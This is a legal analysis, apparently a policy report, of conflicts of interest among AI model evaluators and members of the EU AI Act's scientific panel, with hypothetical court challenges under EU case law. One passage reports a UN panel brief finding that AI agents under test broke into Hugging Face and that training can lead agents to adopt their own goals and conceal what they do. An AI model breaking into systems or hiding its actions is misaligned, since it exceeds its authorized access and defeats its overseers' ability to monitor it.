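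A contract like that could cause serious difficulty in an official evaluation. Suppose the Commission asks an evaluator to list its recent work for developers, and the evaluator has promised B not to reveal that B is a client. If the evaluator leaves B off the list, the Commission cannot assess the tie, and A may learn of it later from someone else. In the Formindep case, the French court held missing declarations against the authority that should have had them. The Commission could avoid this by refusing to appoint anyone whose contracts prevent a full declaration. If the evaluator disclosed the details of B's contract to the Commission, the Commission could keep them confidential.

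If B gives an evaluator free computing credits that work only for testing B's models, the evaluator gains little beyond the ability to do the test. Credits that the evaluator can spend on its own research are more like a grant, because they save it money that it would otherwise have to raise. A would have a better argument that these credits create a conflict of interest, especially if B could stop them at any time.

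Access may matter more to evaluators than payment. Testers who can only chat with a model may miss a dangerous ability or overestimate one, so they want to examine the model's internals and talk to the people who built it. A developer that grants this access voluntarily can refuse it next time, which gives evaluators a reason to be tactful. Evaluators appointed by the Commission depend less on the developer's goodwill, because the Commission can order it to give access. But they may later need B's goodwill for their own research.

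The dependence could grow with embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get long-term access, much like an employee's, to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* announced a workshop on this method for January 2027. The questions for discussion include what evaluators may publish, when a developer may delay or black out parts of a report, and whether the report should then state if the missing parts affect its conclusions. The Commission also asks whether evaluators should rotate and observe cooling-off periods. Both would make sense, since someone who has spent a year among a developer's staff may have made friends there or begun to think of applying for a job. The drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator needs time to learn how the company's systems work.

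### An evaluator that also works for a rival

Suppose the Commission appoints a firm to test whether A's model can carry out cyberattacks. The firm also has a contract to test B's next model before release. The firm finds A's model dangerous, and the Commission orders A to restrict the model. A asks the General Court to annul the order because of the firm's contract with B.

The Banco Popular rulings, which accepted a valuer despite its work for another company, would not help the Commission much if it cited them. A restriction on A's model could send A's customers to B, whereas Deloitte's valuation could not affect Santander. The Commission also knows who A's main rivals are before it appoints anyone, while the Board could not have checked Deloitte's ties to an unknown buyer. And the firm does the same kind of work for B as on A's model, but Deloitte's audit of Santander was unrelated to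 its valuation of Banco Popular. *Hopveus* is the closer precedent, and it favours A if customers could see the two models as alternatives.

The firm might say that it only tests B's model and does not help to build it. That would reduce the concern, since the firm's fee does not depend on B's sales, but would not remove it, because B is still a client the firm wants to keep. The Court of Justice took a similar view of the investigator in *Hopveus*, who was testing a possible rival drug and not selling it.

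The Commission would have a better case if the work for B were unrelated. A large consultancy might have one team that tests AI models and another, in a different country, that advises B on its pension scheme. The rules for bank valuers treat such separation as relevant, and a written policy keeping the teams apart would help. A specialist firm with 25 employees cannot offer the same reassurance, because the people who test A's model probably talk regularly with the people who test B's.

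The outcome might also be different if the evaluation could not benefit B. Suppose A has permanently withdrawn the model, and the Commission only wants to know whether A gave it false information about an old version. B would not gain customers from the answer, though it might welcome the bad publicity for A. The reasoning about Santander would help the Commission, but only if the Commission could explain why the evaluation's findings made no real difference to B. It would still be simpler to appoint a firm without the contract.

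### An evaluator that reviews its own finding

The Banco Popular rulings are more useful to the Commission when the only objection to an evaluator is its earlier work on the same model. Suppose a firm spends four days testing A's model in March and reports that the model might help an amateur make a toxin. The firm warns that its result is provisional and that it had no access to the model's inner workings. In September the Commission asks the same firm for a full evaluation. The firm now has six weeks, complete access and a newer set of tests, and it again concludes that the model is dangerous.

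A could object that the firm wanted to prove itself right, but A would probably lose, because the March report was tentative and the September evaluation used new evidence. The firm would have an even stronger position if it had lowered its estimate of the danger, for example by finding that the model gave useful help with 12 steps of the process instead of 20. Unlike Deloitte's revision, this would have moved the result towards the complaining party's view.

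The facts could easily be less favourable. The March report might have called the danger proven, and the Commission might have asked the firm only to recheck the transcripts of the same tests. There would then be no new evidence, and admitting a mistake would embarrass the firm in front of its customers. In that case, the doubt that the General Court accepted in principle in *Molina Fernández* would be much harder to remove.

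A would then do better to rely on *August Wolff* and the Icelandic hospital case, in which people had to assess a dispute after their employer had taken a side. The Commission could answer that both employers were defending themselves in court and that the firm is not. A judge might accept that distinction, but the Commission would still have to explain why it could not find anyone else to read the transcripts, a task that would take a competent chemist perhaps a few days.

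Retesting a changed model is less of a problem. If A adds new safeguards in May and the firm tests them in June, the firm can find that they work without admitting that it was wrong in March. Using the same firm may help A, because the firm can repeat its earlier tests exactly and show how much the model has improved. A different firm might use harder tests, making the new version look no safer than the old one.

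The firm may have done its earlier work for a different client. If A hired it before the model's release and received a favourable report, and the Commission then appoints it to test the same model, the firm has a reason to find the model safe again. A has no reason to object, but the Commission should still worry, because it needs to know whether the model is dangerous. If B paid for the earlier report and it was unfavourable to A, the firm would have a reputation to protect and a client who might benefit from another unfavourable report. Deloitte's hedging and new data would then be of little help to the Commission, because they address only the objection that the firm is reviewing its own work.

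## The EU's AI scientific panel tested against the case law

The Single Resolution Board had to vet one firm before each valuation, whereas the AI Office has to vet a scientific panel of 60 people, who can send it a qualified alert whenever a majority of them agrees. The rules bar developers' current employees and most of their contractors from the panel, but leave the Office to judge many other ties. Whether a court upholds a designation may therefore depend more on who drafted the alert than on who sits on the panel.

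### Who the members are

The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. They serve for two years, and the Commission can reappoint them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* reserves one to three places for nationals of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if they have qualified applicants. At most 12 members can come from elsewhere. These quotas make it somewhat harder to avoid conflicts of interest, because a small country may have only one or two applicants with the right skills.

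Most panel members work in academia, and the others work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society, according to the European Commission. The Commission publishes their biographies and declarations of interests in a single file. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS (2026)). The University of Cambridge says the panel includes three current and two former members of one of its research centres. Sharing a network or an employer is not a tie to a developer, but if a developer gave money to an institution where several members work, the same doubt could arise about all of them.

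### What Article 10 excludes

Article 68 of the EU AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of any provider. A provider is a company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even free of charge. Members may not take instructions from anyone. The AI Office must have procedures to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest".

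Article 10 of the 2025 regulation defines independence more narrowly. During their term, members may not be employees of a provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Without those last words, the ban would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, because they have a contract with OpenAI. A university that offers the public a free chatbot may well be a provider too, and the ban would then exclude all its professors. The Court of Justice avoided a similar result in the Aplidin case by refusing to treat all the staff of a university hospital as drug company employees.

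The same words also let the Office approve a contract that would alarm a competitor. If a panel member occasionally tests models for company B, the Office might decide that the fee is too small to matter. Company A could then cite the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), under which applicants must not have a job or contract with a provider, with no exception for harmless ones. In *Hopveus*, the Court held the EMA to its own published guidelines. The Commission would reply that the call only summarises the regulation, and that nobody could have meant to ban chatbot subscriptions. This reply is convincing for subscriptions but less so for paid consultancy.

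According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), an earlier draft from October 2024 required appointees to have no conflicts of interest. The final text requires only independence from providers, so it does not expressly disqualify people who work for think tanks or copyright holders. Under the draft, a developer could have treated almost any conflict of interest as a breach of the regulation itself. For most ties, it now has to rely on the Charter's duty of impartiality, which leaves more room for argument but which the Commission cannot relax by changing its own regulation.

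### The ties that remain possible

Applicants had to complete a declaration form with eight headings, and members must update it when their circumstances change. The table compares the ban with what members must declare.

| Tie | Does Article 10 bar it? | What the member must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at, or contract with, a developer | Yes, if it could affect independence | The job or contract |
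| Past job or consultancy | No | Any in the past five years |
| Shares in a developer | Not expressly | Current holdings above €10,000, or with at least 5% of the votes, in one company |
| Developer's grant to the member's institution | Usually not | Support in the past five years, including non-monetary support |
| Funder that also invests in a developer | No | The funder's support, but not its investments |
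| Post at an advocacy group | No | Paid or unpaid posts in the past five years |
| Partner, parent or child with ties to a developer | No | Any such interest that others could see as undermining independence |

The guidance to applicants points out that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict of interest, but some of these ties would worry a court more than others. A researcher who left company B the day before applying was eligible, whereas the EMA restricts many former employees and consultants for three years. A former employee might also have kept half a million euros of shares in B. The form would reveal them, but Article 10 does not clearly forbid them. Smaller holdings need not be listed under investments, so a member could own €9,000 of shares in each of five developers, €45,000 in all, without listing any of them there.

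Shared funders are harder to trace. Suppose a foundation pays half the budget of a member's institute and has also invested in B. The member has to declare the foundation's support but may not know what else the foundation owns. If the money came from a wealthy individual instead, the question on research support might not cover it, because it mentions only organisations. A final, general question about anything else that could undermine independence may fill that gap. In court, A would have to show that the funder stands to gain if the Commission designates A's model, and that the member has reason to please the funder. This argument takes more steps than one based on a consultancy with B, and each step weakens the doubt about the member.

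Members must also declare roles in which they defended an opinion on AI, and expert testimony they gave for an organisation in court or to regulators. They don't have to list every open letter they signed, which fits the courts' lenient treatment of opinions. A role at a campaign group would matter more if the group were demanding action against the model under review.

Critics disagree about how strict the Commission should be. In a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) warned that developers would win in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. It said the Commission could not hope to manage conflicts of interest and had to eliminate them, which it thought would not be difficult, since public money already funds the best academics in Europe. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's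 Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argues for younger members who are "actively shaping the development of frontier AI" and against a panel of retirees. The ICCL is right about the legal risk, but the Court of Justice has never required a complete absence of ties. The ICCL's suggestion to put experts with conflicts of interest on the Commission's separate advisory forum is more practical, because the Commission could still hear them without letting them draft or vote on alerts.

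### Withdrawal, rapporteurs and votes

If the Office finds a conflict of interest, it can reject an applicant or appoint the person with restrictions. It can exclude a member from meetings, from drafting, from discussing certain items "and/or" from voting on them. After *Hopveus*, the Office should be wary of excluding a member only from the vote, since an expert who joins the discussion can still raise a legitimate doubt. The Office also checks applicants' publications and other public information for conflicts, so it does not depend entirely on what they declare.

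The details belong in the panel's rules of procedure, which the panel adopts in agreement with its secretariat. The AI Office runs the secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The rules must cover independence and voting, and the Commission must publish them. The Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions the members' declarations but no rules of procedure. If the panel issued an alert before adopting such rules, a developer could argue that an important guarantee was missing.

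When the Office gives the panel a task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors, and must consider possible conflicts of interest when choosing them. Members can also decide to prepare an alert on their own initiative. The secretariat is still responsible for identifying and managing conflicts of interest, but the 2025 regulation does not expressly require it to check the person drafting the alert before the work starts. An alert is one of the most consequential things the panel can produce, yet it may get less vetting at the outset than a task from the Office. The Commission also pays rapporteurs only for tasks the Office has requested, so a member who drafts an alert unasked probably does so on an employer's time. This is a problem if a rival of the developer concerned helps to pay for that time.

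Rapporteurs can also know much more than the other members. With the support of a third of the panel (20 members), a rapporteur can ask the Office to obtain documents from a developer. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read them, so up to 57 people may have to vote on an alert without having seen the evidence behind it. The rules of procedure can allow a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. If the panel used this for alerts, the majority could include members who had not read the draft.

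When the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model, the regulation requires it to check whether the appointment could affect the member's impartiality in a current panel task and, if so, to give that task to someone else. The regulation does not require a check on whether a member who has just drafted an alert can evaluate the model with an open mind.

Record-keeping could also cause problems. According to the privacy statement attached to the call, the responsible unit keeps applicants' personal data, including their declarations, only for the panel's two-year term, and a lawsuit can easily last longer. In the Formindep case, the French health authority lost because it could not produce four declarations from about five years earlier. The Commission would be wise to keep the declarations until the last appeal is over, and a developer would be wise to save copies as soon as it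 hears of an alert.

### The UN panel and its funders

The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members. It advises governments and cannot designate a model, so a developer cannot ask the EU courts to annul its findings. But the UN panel has already faced the kind of criticism that the EU panel might face after issuing its first alert.

Conflicts of interest came up as soon as the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's AI panel. Ukraine abstained from the vote and questioned the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The resolution that created the panel did not explain how the panel would get its rules of procedure (CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, member states decide on rules that cover conflicts of interest.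 The UN's *Panel Members* page lists people from the private sector. The EU rules would exclude any who worked for an AI developer.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (July 2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. The panel had also not published individual members' declarations. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture, and recommended a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on when members must withdraw. Such ties are common in this field, and their own article discloses two, so readers can take them into account. One of the writers had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the publisher has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

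On 21 September the panel published a brief on how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's findings, including that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also sits on the EU panel. If the EU panel issued an alert about an OpenAI model, the company might object that anyone who had endorsed the brief had already made up their mind. The objection would probably fail, because the brief assesses a past incident rather than the model under review.

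Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither these ties nor the acknowledgement in the headline shows that any member was biased or that the brief was wrong. Ties like these could also bias a brief in either direction. A donor with money in OpenAI would presumably prefer a mild brief, and this one was severe, but a donor with money only in a rival might welcome a severe one. A company relying on such a tie in court would have to explain which result the donor would have wanted.

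The EU panel has an advantage here because its members' declarations are public, but shared funders are a weak point for both panels. The AI Office should also be careful what it tells the press. If it acknowledged a conflict of interest on its panel after a designation, the developer would quote it in court, and the Commission could hardly go on arguing that there was no legitimate doubt. The Commission would do better to withdraw the decision and repeat the work, as it did with Aplidin.

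### A challenge to a designation below the threshold

Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, 60% of the threshold. A member of the scientific panel who runs a university laboratory drafts an alert about it. A's rival, company B, gives the laboratory €300,000 a year, a third of its budget, and will decide in December whether to continue the grant. The member has declared the grant, and the Office has not objected. In October 2027 the panel adopts the alert with 36 votes. In January 2028 the Commission designates A's model, citing both the alert and its own analysis.

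Article 10 probably does not bar the member, because B's contract is with the university. The Commission would add that the Court of Justice gave the EMA broad discretion over such rules, and that the EMA's current policy still lets researchers with company grants do much of its work. A would answer that the money supports the member's own laboratory, that B could stop it within weeks, and that many customers could use B's model instead of A's. The Commission could not easily cite a shortage of experts, since 59 other panel members could have drafted the alert. A would probably persuade the court that the grant raised a legitimate doubt. A's chances would be much lower if B funded a different department or the grant had ended three years earlier.

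The Commission might then point out that the alert needed 31 votes and would have had 35 without the rapporteur. This would not help much after *Hopveus*, because the rapporteur may have persuaded the others. A better argument is that the panel is much larger than a drug advisory group. But the rapporteur wrote the text and chose the evidence, and may have been one of only three people to read A's documents. The argument would be stronger if the member with the grant had only been one of the 36 who voted in favour.

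The Commission's best reply is that the panel is one step further from the decision than drug experts are. The Commission nearly always follows the CHMP's opinion, whereas an alert from the panel only gives it a reason to make its own assessment, and it can designate a model without an alert. This is a real difference from *August Wolff*, where the expert led the CHMP's work, but less of one from *Hopveus*, where the experts belonged to a group that only advised the CHMP. That group was formally further from the final decision than the AI panel is, and the Court still thought its opinion could be decisive.

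The case would probably depend on what the Commission did between October and January. A would probably lose if the Office's engineers tested the model themselves, counted its business users and reached a conclusion that does not need the alert, because the alert would then have done little more than draw their attention to the model. A could still argue from *August Wolff* that a failure by one body can make the whole procedure unlawful. A would probably win if the decision repeats three pages of the alert and adds a paragraph agreeing with them. The example falls between these two cases, since the decision cites both sources. The Commission would have been safer not citing the alert at all.

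The Office's own assessment would also be less useful if the rapporteur who drafted the alert had helped with it. The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, test the model or restrict it. If it does any of these, the secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measure. The 2025 regulation does not forbid choosing the person who drafted the alert for one of these roles. If the Office had tested A's model on that person's advice, A would have had a second reason to complain.

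The Commission could still repair the damage if A objected in November. The panel can correct or withdraw an alert through the Office's secure system, and another member could redraft it for a new vote. That might take a few months, much like the EMA's repeat of the lecanemab meeting. But A may not know whom to object to. The Commission has to publish the panel members' names, but the regulation does not require it to say who drafted an alert.

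If A won, the General Court would annul the designation, and any fine based on it would lose its legal basis. The court would not declare the model safe, remove the member from the panel or forbid a new designation. The Commission could return to the point where the problem arose and have someone else draft the alert, or it could designate the model based on its own evidence. To recover what it had spent on extra safety work, A would have to bring a separate claim and prove a sufficiently serious breach of its rights, which is difficult.

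All this would take years. The first Aplidin judgment took two years, and the Hopveus case took almost four with the appeal. At that pace, A would get its first judgment in about 2030 and a final one in about 2032. OpenAI, for comparison, introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 and had moved on to GPT-6 Astra by November 2026. By 2032 A's model would probably have had several successors, some of which the Commission might have designated separately.

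A might sue anyway, especially if it had been slow to meet its new duties and feared a fine. It might also want to stop the same member from drafting alerts about its later models. But if A had already withdrawn the model and faced no fine, the court might find that there was nothing left to decide. A developer that mainly wants to escape the extra duties would usually do better to ask for a reassessment.

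### The same rapporteur and a model above the threshold

Now suppose A trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold. The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, so nobody has to issue an alert. A notifies the Commission but argues that the model is exceptionally harmless, because A trained it mostly to translate between rare languages and it performs badly at everything else. The Commission asks the panel for advice, and the member whose laboratory has the grant from B drafts a reply recommending that the Commission reject A's arguments. The Commission does so.

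The grant raises the same doubt as before, but the member has less influence on the result. A has to prove that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the arguments for insufficient evidence. The Commission could explain the rejection without mentioning the panel if A submitted two pages and no test results. But if A submitted 200 pages of tests and the member explained why they were unreliable, the advice could well be decisive, and A would have a good case.

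A would gain less by winning than it would if its model were below the threshold. The court would annul the Commission's rejection of A's arguments but not the presumption, so the model would probably keep its systemic-risk status while the Commission reconsidered those arguments with different advice. If the Commission had decided without the panel, A could not have based a challenge on a panel member's ties.

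The Commission cannot rely on the threshold in this way later on. Suppose it hires the same member to test A's model for hacking skills and then requests that A reduce the risk. Under Article 93, that request must rest on the evaluation, however much computing power A used. The member would be more closely involved in this decision than in the designation, and the Commission could not say that it would have acted without the evaluation. A restriction that depends on one person's tests is therefore probably the easiest decision in the procedure to challenge. The next easiest is a designation below the threshold that relies on an alert, which is much easier to challenge than a rejection of arguments like A's.

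### Trade secrets and a rival's grant

Requests for documents can harm a developer even before anyone decides anything about its model. Suppose the member, with the support of 20 colleagues, asks for A's training records. The Office must weigh the request against A's interest in protecting its trade secrets, and can refuse access if it foresees a risk to confidentiality. Before seeing the records, the member has to promise to use them only for the stated purpose and describe how they will stay secure. A would still have good reason to object to showing its methods to a laboratory that B partly funds.

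The cigarette makers raised a similar fear about the FDA's committee and lost, because they could not show that anyone was about to misuse their information. A might do better in the EU if it challenged the request for documents before handing them over. The 2025 regulation describes the Office as preparing "a decision" to issue such a request, which slightly strengthens the argument that A can challenge it at once. A could also ask the court to suspend the request until judgment, to protect its secrets. The Commission would reply that members have a legal duty of confidentiality and that it can dismiss those who break it. The Commission could avoid the dispute by appointing a rapporteur with no tie to B before anyone opens the files.
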